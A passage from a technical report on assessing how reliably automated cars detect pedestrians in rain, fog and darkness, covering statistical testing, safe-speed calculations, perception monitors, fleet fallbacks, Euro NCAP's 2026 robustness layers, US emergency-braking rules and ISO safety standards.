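The engineer can instead vary the thickness of the fog in the Koschmieder formula. In the toy example, the difference in brightness shrinks to *t* times its clear-air value, so the score is 0.8*t* and stays above the threshold while *t* is above 0.625. This proves that the detector will find a pedestrian 50 metres away in any fog with a visibility above about 420 metres, by the 2% convention. The proof applies only to the uniform, daylit fog that the formula describes. ISO/IEC calls such stand-ins for real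 conditions "proxy specifications", and only measurements can show whether a proxy resembles the weather.

### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO/IEC is preparing a companion standard on statistical methods, 24029-3, and the draft is dated 8 December 2025. BSI made it available to British readers on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, 2026), and the Finnish consultation on the ISO/IEC text closed on 6 April 2026. Until ISO/IEC publishes a final version, the text can change and nobody can claim to comply with an international standard on the subject.

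ISO/IEC (2025) calls for testers to measure each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. The two main kinds of result the draft accepts are the drop in performance between normal and changed conditions, and the share of individual tests that the system fails, such as images in which added rain makes a detection disappear. For the second, the draft recommends pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test. It also calls for another check when a network moves to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can alter the network's output.

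The draft also covers methods that search for rare failures, including multi-level splitting, which estimates a failure rate in stages. Suppose simulated rain pushes a pedestrian's score below 0.7 in one case out of ten, a tenth of those cases fall below 0.6, and a tenth of those fall below the threshold of 0.5. Multiplying the three shares gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. By concentrating on the worst cases at each stage, a tester could in ideal conditions estimate this rate to within about 10% from 8,000 simulated images, compared with about 100,000 for plain random sampling. The draft warns that such methods are "not sound", meaning that they can find failures but can't prove that none remain.

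The draft's pass rule counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, and doesn't mention a margin for chance. A car that detects ten out of ten pedestrians has a measured miss rate of zero and would meet a 1% limit, although the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. The draft does require test data that represent the domain, and ten encounters would hardly be enough for that. A maker should still compare the upper bound, rather than the measured rate, with the limit.

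### What each method can claim

| Method | What it can claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Counting encounters | With 95% confidence, the miss rate in this condition is below a stated figure | The encounters are independent and typical of later use |
| Counting miles | The whole car's rate of crashes, injuries or deaths is below a stated figure | Later driving involves similar conditions and the same software |
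| Conformal risk control | The expected share of objects missed in the next image is within the budget | Calibration and test images are exchangeable |
| Rare-event simulation | Failures under simulated disturbances have an estimated probability | The simulation resembles real weather |
| Formal verification | No change within a stated bound makes the detector fail on this image | The bound describes the real disturbance |

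Counting encounters is the only direct way to check whether the car meets a 1% limit on misses on wet nights. The maker could test 15 combinations that together include every pair of conditions, which would take 4,485 encounters without a miss, with those in rain spread over dozens of storms. The other 165 combinations would remain untested. Simulation can help find the most dangerous of them, and the maker has to justify the rest in its safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe.

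## What the car should do when its perception gets worse

To meet an equal-risk rule in bad weather, a car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect a pedestrian. It therefore has to estimate what that distance currently is.

### Matching speed to detection distance

The distance the car covers while it reacts, plus the distance it covers while it brakes, must fit within the distance at which it reliably detects a pedestrian. If *v* is the speed in metres per second, *r* the reaction time, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the detection distance, the condition is:

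*vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

The highest speed that meets it is √(*a*²*r*² + 2*ad*) − *ar*. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Conditions | Detection distance | Reaction time | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | about 108 km/h |
| Dry, dark night | 40 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | about 74 km/h |
| Wet night | 40 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | about 64 km/h |
| Wet night, slower detection | 40 m | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | about 56 km/h |
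| Very slippery road at night | 40 m | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² | about 47 km/h |
| Dense fog, wet road | 20 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | about 43 km/h |

The drop from 108 to 64 km/h comes mostly from the shorter detection distance, since weaker braking alone would still allow 93 km/h. A car that stayed at 80 km/h on the wet night would hit the pedestrian at just over 50 km/h.

The detection distance has to be the distance by which the tracker has accepted nearly every pedestrian, say 99%. If a maker used the average distance instead, the car would detect roughly half of all pedestrians too late. The reaction time includes the software's delay, as *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) points out, so a detector that needs more frames in the rain also lowers the safe speed. The same paper gives friction values of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. These correspond to braking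 at about 1 to 6 m/s², so the car must estimate grip as well as visibility. The robotaxi company Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road and adjust speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction.

Road engineers assume much slower reactions and gentler braking. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites the American design values of 2.5 seconds and 3.4 m/s², which give a standard stopping distance of 85 metres at 60 km/h. With those values, a detection distance of 40 metres would allow only about 36 km/h. A maker that claims 64 km/h therefore has to show that its car reacts faster and brakes harder than this on a wet road.

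The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian is in view. If she steps out from behind a parked vehicle, the detection distance is the car's distance from her at that moment. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) considers a car on a 50 km/h road that passes 1 metre from a large parked camper van. To be able to stop for someone hidden behind the van, the car has to start slowing about 20 metres beforehand and briefly drive at less than 1 metre per second. Few operators would accept that at every parked van, so even in good weather, a maker has to decide which sudden appearances to allow for.

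### Measuring how well the car sees

Degradation detection identifies when the sensors can no longer detect their surroundings well enough and triggers a warning or fallback. One approach is to measure visibility directly, either by checking how clearly lane markings stand out from the road at different distances or by using the light that droplets scatter back to a lidar. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes a measure based on data from the car's own sensors, including raindrops on their windows. Waymo developed it with the help of dedicated visibility instruments. The result is a number for meteorological visibility, which the car can compare directly with a limit in its operational design domain.

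Dirt needs a different check, which can look for any patch of the image that stays the same while the car moves, since it is probably caused by something on the lens. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) presents a network that recognises twelve kinds of camera degradation, gives the camera an overall health score and marks the unreliable parts of the image. Its training images were all artificially degraded, so a manufacturer would need to test it on real dirt and fog.

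A car with a detailed map can also use landmarks to check its perception. If it normally recognises a certain road sign from 100 metres but today only from 45, its range has fallen by about half. This tests the detector on something known to be there, which is rarely possible in ordinary driving. But a reflective sign is much easier to see than a pedestrian in a dark coat, so the car can't assume it would detect both from the same distance.

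Disagreement between sensors is a less specific signal. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes from nuScenes. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the lidar detector found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. The detectors disagreed on about a third of the pedestrians in ordinary driving data, so a monitor that raised an alarm at each disagreement would do so almost constantly. The monitor has to detect an unusual rate of disagreement instead, and it would still miss the largest group, the pedestrians that neither detector found.

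### Why the detector's confidence is a poor guide

The simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's confidence scores fall, could fail in fog. Pedestrians the detector misses have no scores, so if fog hides the distant ones and leaves only the near ones, the average score may rise.

The confidence scores of the remaining boxes can also become misleading. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, finds that a shift in conditions can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the class and size of the object. For DETR, one of the detectors Mahin and colleagues tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Engineers can correct the scores, but this doesn't improve the detections themselves. In an experiment Taylor and colleagues summarise, recalibration made the scores more accurate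 in simulated fog, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately than in clear air.

Some researchers train a second network to predict the detector's errors. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames to estimate whether the detector is missing an object or soon will. This monitor outperformed a matched one that used a single frame. *LFA* (2026) does something similar for camera images and suggests using the result to alert the driver or begin stopping the car. Such monitors are also trained models, so unfamiliar weather can degrade them along with the detector.

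### Late alarms and false alarms

Suppose a car doing 108 km/h drives into a rainstorm where its safe speed is only 64 km/h. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², it needs about four seconds and 100 metres to slow to that speed. Over that distance, it couldn't stop in time for a pedestrian at the edge of its detection range. An alarm that comes five seconds late adds another 150 metres. This is a good reason to use forecasts and reports from cars ahead as well as the car's own sensors.

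False alarms slow the car on a clear road, where a driver behind may not expect it, and teach human drivers to ignore warnings. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures the trade-off between false alarms and missed collisions for a monitor that predicts when a car's planned path would hit something. The monitor caught between 34% and 54% of these collisions, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The test was open-loop and used only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a tolerable rate such as one false alarm an hour.

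Weather alarms can be rarer because visibility changes over minutes, so the monitor can average over several seconds. The maker can also use two thresholds. If the car slows when visibility falls below 200 metres but speeds up again only after visibility has stayed above 250 metres for a minute, it won't switch back and forth at the edge of a fog bank.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

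The mildest response is to slow down and leave more space. The car can then give up manoeuvres that require a long view, such as turning across oncoming traffic. A blocked camera on the left might rule out only lane changes to the left. The car needs to hand over control or stop only when the remaining driving is also too risky.

Handing control to the driver works best when the fault affects the car but not the human. If mud covers a camera but the windscreen is clean, the driver can still see the road, whereas fog impairs both the driver's view and the car's perception. With driver assistance, the driver should at least have been watching the road already. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), such systems should warn the driver before reaching a limit they detect and withdraw their assistance in a controllable way. However, a driver who has come to rely on the system may notice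 the fog only when the assistance stops.

A Level 3 car may have to hand control to someone who was reading. If that person needs ten seconds to look up and understand a foggy road, a car travelling at 64 km/h covers about 180 metres first. The car has to drive that distance safely by itself, so it must slow down before requesting a takeover and still be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond.

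A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, by itself. Stopping at once in its lane is the simplest way to do this, but often a bad one. Drivers behind it at 60 km/h need the 85 metres mentioned above to stop, so in fog with 50 metres of visibility they may see the stopped car too late. It is usually safer to continue slowly to a lay-by or side street, but the car can do this only if it reacts while its perception is still good enough to get there.

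Weather also affects many cars at once. When streets flooded in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, one Waymo car blocked an intersection and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes two similar failures that happened without bad weather. A power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets in 2025, and at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in April 2026. A stop that is acceptable for a single car can hold up ambulances when dozens of cars stop together, so an operator has to assess the fallback for the whole fleet.

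### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar as well

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The companies disagree about what limits a self-driving car. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras supply enough information, New India Abroad reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued by comparison with people, who drive with eyes and a brain (quoted in Teslarati). Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, replied in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

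Elluswamy may well be right on a clear day, but Thirumalai has the better argument in fog or darkness, because no software can recover contrast that has disappeared into the camera's noise. The comparison with human drivers is also weaker at night, because most pedestrian deaths involving them happen then. Cameras alone could still meet an equal-risk rule if the car recognises when its visibility is poor, but it would have to drive more slowly and spend more hours out of service.

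Musk's other argument is that extra sensors do harm. In an August 2025 post reproduced by Teslarati, he wrote that when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, the car can't determine which is right, and that Tesla had turned off its radars "to increase safety". The problem is real, as the fusion experiments with a blocked camera showed. But if the camera is wrong, removing the second sensor leaves the error in place and the car with no way to detect it. A maker can also design for disagreement. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, keeps its camera subsystem separate from its radar and lidar subsystem so that each can back up the other.

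Musk added that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflict. Futurism replied that Waymo had been testing there since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later carried paying passengers on highways. It has since withdrawn from them, after California barred it in November 2026, but the state cited incidents with construction sites and emergency vehicles.

Tesla cites its driver assistance as evidence from the road. Krisher (2021) reported that when Tesla dropped radar in 2021, Consumer Reports withdrew its top recommendation from the affected cars and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to do the same. According to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, Tesla later said that these models had kept or improved their safety ratings and did better at emergency braking for pedestrians than the versions with radar. That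 answers the fear that removing radar would make the assistance worse overall, but it doesn't show how a driverless car would cope in fog, because Tesla intends these features for a fully attentive driver.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's data make a "clear" case for using all three sensors. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three than with any removed, but neither account gives figures. Axios also notes that strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

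The public research partly supports Waymo. In Cao and colleagues' results, the camera detector found 42% of pedestrians, and adding everything the lidar detector found would raise this to 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to cameras, because a detection counted only if its footprint, seen from above, overlapped the true one by at least 0.3. Cameras are poor at judging distance, and for a person 0.7 metres across, an error of 40 centimetres is enough to fail this test. The evidence for radar is weaker. In *CLOCs-R* (2026), adding radar to a camera and lidar system raised its score at 30 to 50 metres only from 0.857 to about 0.87, in tests that excluded night driving. Radar's main advantage is in bad weather, so such tests probably understate it. A fairer comparison would run the best camera-only system and the best combined system on the same recordings, made on wet nights by a car with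 cameras, lidar and radar.

### How operators limit service in bad weather

Waymo says its cars drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. But in July 2025 a Waymo manager told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated driverless operation in snow, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

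Waymo combines readings from its cars into a map that tracks fog banks as they move through a city, and uses the map to guide its operations. Weather stations are often too far away to track the fog, since many are at airports and conditions can differ within a few kilometres.

Floods have caused the most trouble, partly because they do not reduce visibility. The sensors may work perfectly and show a flat, wet surface but not how deep the water is, so a monitor for dirty lenses or fog won't detect a problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), the company's response included changing its operations in heavy rain and limiting access to areas at risk of flash floods.

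A month later, another empty car stopped in deep water in Atlanta. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports that the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any of the warnings Waymo relies on to plan its service. Waymo then paused service in six southern cities. An operator that waits for official warnings will sometimes act too late, so its cars also need to detect standing water of unknown depth and stay out of it.

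In San Francisco that November, Waymo first paused service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck. For the next storm, it acted on the forecast and stopped service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the rain and the year's highest tides. Pausing early avoids stranded cars, but passengers lose the service in weather when they may need it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that a pause is right in the short term, but a robotaxi service can't depend on good weather in the long term.

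Waymo told riders on 18 November that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). That is enough for a rider, but an assessor would need the rain rate, visibility and water depth at which the cars stop and start again, and evidence that the cars can measure all three.

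## Testing the whole car on a track

Whether a car stops for a pedestrian depends on its detector, tracker, planning software, brakes and tyres. A track test measures their combined result by driving a real car towards a dummy and recording whether it stops and, if not, its speed at impact. The best-known tests of this kind assess automatic emergency braking.

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, publishes safety ratings for car buyers. Its 2026 rules are the first to award points specifically for robustness.

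### Why Euro NCAP added robustness

Euro NCAP has tested emergency braking since 2014, using the same few speeds and positions for every car. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain that a maker can tune a car to these fixed conditions, so that it scores well but does worse after small, realistic changes. Palao and Schram work for Euro NCAP, so this is the programme's own account of its reasons. Connected Automated Driving's interview about an EU research project, *How SAFE-UP research supports Euro NCAP’s future vehicle safety assessment*, describes a similar gap, with cars on average correctly detecting a high share of hazards in track scenarios but a low share in real traffic.

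Part of the remedy is to test more cases. Euro NCAP used to test sudden braking by the car ahead at one speed and one point of impact, with two following distances and two rates of braking, which made four cases. The new version has eleven speeds and seven points of impact, or 77 combinations, before any robustness layer is added. A laboratory can't run them all, so it checks a random sample.

### Points, predictions and random checks

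Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) gives 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions, divided as follows:

| Part of the score | Points | Share | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Range | 48 | 80% | speed and point of impact, within basic limits |
| Extended Range | 6 | 10% | more difficult speeds and points of impact |
| Robustness Layers | 6 | 10% | one further change, such as the pedestrian's direction or glare |

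The procedure for a pedestrian scenario is:

1. The maker predicts the result for every combination of speed and point of impact, as a colour from green (no collision) to red (a fast one). It can base the predictions on simulation or simply declare them.
2. Euro NCAP randomly picks three combinations from the Standard Range and two from the Extended Range, leaving out those the maker predicted would be red.
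3. It also randomly picks one robustness layer from those the maker claims the car can handle. The draw covers only "Decision & Control" layers, which change the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction, or have a person drive the test car instead of a robot.
4. The laboratory runs the Standard Range tests with that layer added. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test and runs the remaining ones without it.
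5. If the car also misses its prediction without the layer, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

For some of the more difficult layers, such as a pedestrian crossing 3 km/h faster, the car passes with any result except red. If it fails a layer in two pedestrian scenarios, that layer counts as failed in all of them.

A car can lose a large share of its points if its maker overstates the basic predictions. A maker that declared its predictions keeps 67% of the Standard Range points for a scenario if two of the three tests match, and none if only one does. With simulation that meets Euro NCAP's rules, one match out of three still earns 33%. If the maker overstates a robustness layer, the car loses only that layer's small share of the points. However, a car must earn at least half of the Standard Range points in a scenario before any layer counts there, so robustness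 can't make up for poor basic performance.

### A pedestrian at night, with headlights behind her

In one scenario, an adult dummy runs across the road from the far side at 8 km/h while the car approaches at test speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. The car uses its low beams, and street lamps light the road. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) requires an average of 20 to 30 lux along the car's path, and less than 1 lux when the street lamps are off.

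The dummy starts 6 metres from the middle of the car's path and reaches full speed after 1.5 metres. If it accelerates evenly, it takes about 3.4 seconds to reach the middle. A car due to hit it there at 50 km/h is 47 metres from that point when the dummy starts to move. The car needs about 18 metres to brake to a stop on the dry track, which leaves it about two seconds to detect the dummy, track it and decide to brake.

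Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes how to add glare. A second car stands in the oncoming lane with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the dummy's path. The dummy runs past these headlights before it enters the test car's lane, so the camera has to detect a dark figure next to a bright light.

A car passes the glare layer with any result except red. At 60 km/h, red means hitting the dummy at more than 30 km/h. A car that slows from 60 to 30 km/h and then hits the dummy therefore passes, although the same collision without glare would earn only a quarter of the points for that speed. The laboratory runs the glare test only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks for it, and otherwise the maker's own data are enough.

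### What the early tests found

Before settling the rules, Euro NCAP's laboratories tried 14 variations of the far-side crossing on four cars. They added speed bumps, cones or a parked car, dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, and made the test car weave slightly. None involved rain or fog.

Palao and colleagues report that cars that performed well generally continued to do so under moderate changes in speed and position, but did worse when they had less time to react. The Decision & Control variations usually had larger effects than those aimed at perception. But some cars braked much less when there was a parked vehicle or a few traffic cones beside the road, even in an otherwise easy scenario. This supports the programme's main argument, since a buyer would expect a car that stops for a pedestrian to do so when the pedestrian is beside a traffic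 cone too. The results don't show how common the problem is, because the laboratories tested only four cars and Palao and colleagues give only a rough indication of how often each variation made a car do worse.

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured perception separately. They fitted one camera and one radar to a car at a Spanish test track and drove it at vehicle-shaped targets. Darkness clearly reduced how often the camera detected the target and how accurately it measured distance and speed, but barely affected the radar. Angling the target also made the camera less accurate, although Euro NCAP classes this as a Decision & Control layer. The random checks can therefore reveal some weaknesses in perception, but they never include darkness, which had the largest effect.

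Palao and colleagues looked at whether the whole car braked, while Perez and colleagues looked at what a car's sensors reported, so the two studies don't conflict about which kind of variation matters more. A car may correctly detect a pedestrian who changes speed and still brake late because its software mispredicted her path. Perez and colleagues also didn't test with pedestrian dummies.

### How Euro NCAP assesses rain and fog

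Euro NCAP does not test cars in rain or fog. Its protocol requires a dry track, no falling rain or snow, and visibility of more than 1 kilometre. Daylight tests also require more than 2,000 lux, and the car must not drive towards or away from direct sun. A working draft of the test matrix listed rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture as possible variations for most scenarios. The final protocol keeps them as a robustness layer but marks that layer "No" under verification tests. The layers for night, headlight glare, clutter and obstructed views are also exempt from routine checks, but the secretariat can request track tests for them.

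The maker instead uses Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) to report how it tested the car in bad weather. The form covers the distance driven, the types of road, and the shares of day and night driving and of dry, wet and snowy roads. It also covers the detection rate, the accuracy of labels and the rate of false braking. For each kind of road user, the maker adds at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, of the system recognising that road user in bad weather.

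The form and clips are weak evidence that a car can detect a pedestrian on a wet night. The form has no space for rain rate or visibility, so "wet" could mean a damp road after a shower. It records detection rates for a whole dataset, which may come mostly from dry conditions. These rates have no pass mark, and a maker can leave out figures it considers commercially sensitive. The maker also chooses the clips. Even if it picked them at random, three successes would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 63%.

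Euro NCAP says the form is meant to check whether the maker has made reasonable efforts to validate the car. It accepts some loss of performance if the function stays available and the maker can explain the loss. This gives makers a reason to collect bad-weather data. They must also declare that the car uses the same strategy to avoid collisions in these conditions as in the track tests. But a buyer can't learn from the rating how much later the car brakes in fog. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" here and call the arrangement transitional.

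### Why rain is hard to repeat on a track

A rating has to be fair to every car, so two laboratories should get the same result from the same model. The protocol allows the test car to be at most 1 km/h over its set speed and 5 centimetres off its line, and the dummy's speed can vary by at most 0.2 km/h. Weather is much harder to control. A Euro NCAP run at 60 km/h starts about 67 metres from the dummy, and the artificial rain at CARISSMA was uneven over such a distance.

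The wet road is a further problem because it affects braking as well as the sensors. Suppose a car starts braking from 60 km/h with 20 metres left. If it decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, it just stops in time. At 6, it hits the dummy at about 22 km/h, which drops the result from green to brown, the lowest band above red. A laboratory with a slightly more slippery track could give the same car a much worse score, even if its perception worked equally well on both tracks. Euro NCAP avoids this on dry tracks by setting a minimum level of grip.

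Waiting for natural rain would slow down a programme that assessed more than 120 cars in 2025, and no two cars would be tested in the same storm. The dummies may also behave differently when wet. Makers train their detectors on real people, and Perez and colleagues warn that changing a test target's appearance can make a system stop recognising it as a person or car. A car might therefore fail in the rain because of the dummy.

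A laboratory could make such a test fairer by measuring detection and braking separately. It could record the distance at which the car begins to brake in artificial rain and compare it with the same car's distance on the same track without rain. This would mostly remove the effect of grip, though not of uneven rain. It would also show how much warning distance the car loses, which is the figure an equal-risk rule needs.

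### The US rule on emergency braking

The United States has taken a different approach with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a legal requirement for new cars and light trucks that NHTSA issued in May 2024. It requires them to brake automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when they are about to hit a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*.

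In the US rule's track tests, the car must not touch the pedestrian dummy, and it has to pass every test. Euro NCAP's points system lets a maker offset a poor night result with good results by day. The US night tests are also darker than most of Euro NCAP's, because the only light comes from the car's own headlights, first on low beam and then on high beam. Driving Vision News, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, argues that street lamps make detection fairly easy for a camera in Euro NCAP's tests. Euro NCAP has one pedestrian test without street lamps, in which the dummy walks along the road in front of the car, but it has no standard test of someone crossing an unlit road. Neither the US rule nor Euro NCAP's protocol includes tests in rain or fog.

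In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian and clarified the warning signals. It requires compliance by 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect, and in what form.

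### Tests and crash data from IIHS and AAA

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has compared track results with real crashes. In a 2022 study of nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020, it found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced the rate of such crashes by 27%. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark on lit roads, but on unlit roads the institute found no difference between cars with and without the system.

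This suggests that a test under street lamps is a poor guide to how a car performs on an unlit road. Euro NCAP runs its night crossings in the kind of light where IIHS found a benefit. The study is observational, so drivers or roads may have differed between the two groups of cars, but those differences would explain the result only if they hid a benefit specifically on unlit roads. Newer cars may do better than the ones studied.

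IIHS began rating cars in the dark that year. It uses an adult dummy that crosses the road or walks along it, and tests with both low and high beams. Only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating.

In January 2025, IIHS published a test of how pedestrians' clothing affects automatic emergency braking. It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing in the dark, under several levels of street lighting. The dummy's outfits included plain black clothing and clothing with reflective strips. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips help human drivers see pedestrians, but they made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to brake.

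Results from three car models can't show how common this is, but the Forester's result shows it is avoidable. The experiment also shows that designers of robustness tests shouldn't assume a change that helps people will help a detector. Euro NCAP includes clothing in its target-appearance layer, but it assesses that layer from the carmaker's data, as it does for weather.

AAA, the American motoring association, has come closest to a repeatable rain test. In 2021 it fitted four 2020 models with a nozzle that sprayed water onto the windscreen in front of the camera, to imitate moderate to heavy rain. With the spray on, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). In tests of lane-keeping assistance, they crossed a lane marking in 69% of runs.

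The method solves much of the repeatability problem because the spray travels with the car and the road stays dry. But the air between the car and the target stays clear, the road doesn't reflect headlights, and the braking distance doesn't increase, so real rain could have larger effects. AAA used a vehicle as the target, so the percentages don't apply to pedestrians. A laboratory could repeat the test fairly cheaply at night with a pedestrian dummy, which would cover at least one cause of misses on a wet night.

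### Whether a 10% weight changes designs

Palao and colleagues accept that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating, and they expect later versions of the protocol to give robustness more weight. The next major update is due in 2029.

Each layer's weight is far below 10%. In the far-side pedestrian crossing, ten layers share 0.125 points, so each is worth 0.0125 of the 60 points. Across all scenarios, the weather layer is worth about 0.75 points, or 1.25% of the frontal collision score. A carmaker would probably not add a sensor to every car for that, especially since it can earn the points with a report and some video clips.

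The wider grid of speeds and positions probably matters more. It also tests robustness, although Euro NCAP counts most of it in the Standard Range. Makers can't predict which combinations the laboratory will pick, so a maker that tuned its car to a few fixed points would risk losing a large part of the 80%. Perez and colleagues expect makers to meet most of the new requirements by adjusting software, a one-time cost, rather than by fitting more accurate sensors, which add to the cost of every car. They expect the night layer to encourage better cameras, though.

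Independent testing in bad weather would probably improve cars more than giving weather a higher weight in the score. If Euro NCAP doubled the points for weather and still relied on the maker's evidence, makers would have more reason to submit the form but little more reason to improve the car. A single randomly chosen test with water on the windscreen would give them a reason to make the car brake in the rain.

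## Industry standards and the safety case

Track tests cover only a few of the situations in which a car can miss a pedestrian. The carmaker also needs to find other dangerous situations, reduce the risk and show an assessor that it has done so. Five industry documents describe how to do this. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

| Document | Subject | What the developer has to do about a missed pedestrian | Edition |
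|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electronics and software | prevent or contain faults that could cause the miss | 2018, with a new edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | hazards that arise although nothing is broken | find the conditions that cause the miss and reduce the risk | 2022, with a new edition in early draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | set requirements for the data and the model, and look for the causes of errors in them | 2024, due for revision |
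| ISO/TS 5083 | automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | show that the risk from the whole system stays within a chosen limit | 2025, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | vehicles that drive without human supervision | argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | third edition, 2023 |

ISO publishes a publicly available specification (PAS) or a technical specification (TS) when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full international standard.

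### Faults, and failures with nothing broken

ISO 26262 applies when something malfunctions, for example when a corroded connector cuts off the camera or a software bug freezes its image. The developer works out which malfunctions could endanger people, sets a safety goal for each hazard, and designs the hardware and software to meet those goals. One goal might be that no single camera fault may stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* covers supporting work such as version control, which helps ensure that the detector a maker sells is the one it tested. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of this part on 14 October 2026. The draft excludes "nominal performance", so it does not cover a camera that works as designed but can't make out a dark coat in the rain.

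ISO 21448 fills that gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality, which includes dangerous behaviour in cars that have no faults. One cause of such behaviour is poor robustness to "diverse environmental conditions" (ISO, 2022). In ISO's model, a triggering condition exposes a design weakness, called a functional insufficiency, and the car then behaves dangerously.

The Tempe crash fits this model well. The triggering condition was Elaine Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk, and the functional insufficiencies were a design that did not account for this and software that discarded her tracking history. With a driver assistance system, ISO would classify inattention like the operator's as indirect misuse, because it makes the system's dangerous behaviour harder to control but doesn't cause it. ISO concedes that design flaws like Uber's could be called systematic faults, but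 says they need different countermeasures from those in ISO 26262.

For heavy rain at night, countermeasures could include a better detector, a lower speed limit, a narrower operational design domain or a handover to the driver. The developer then tests the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and the whole car in known hazardous scenarios, and judges the remaining risk.

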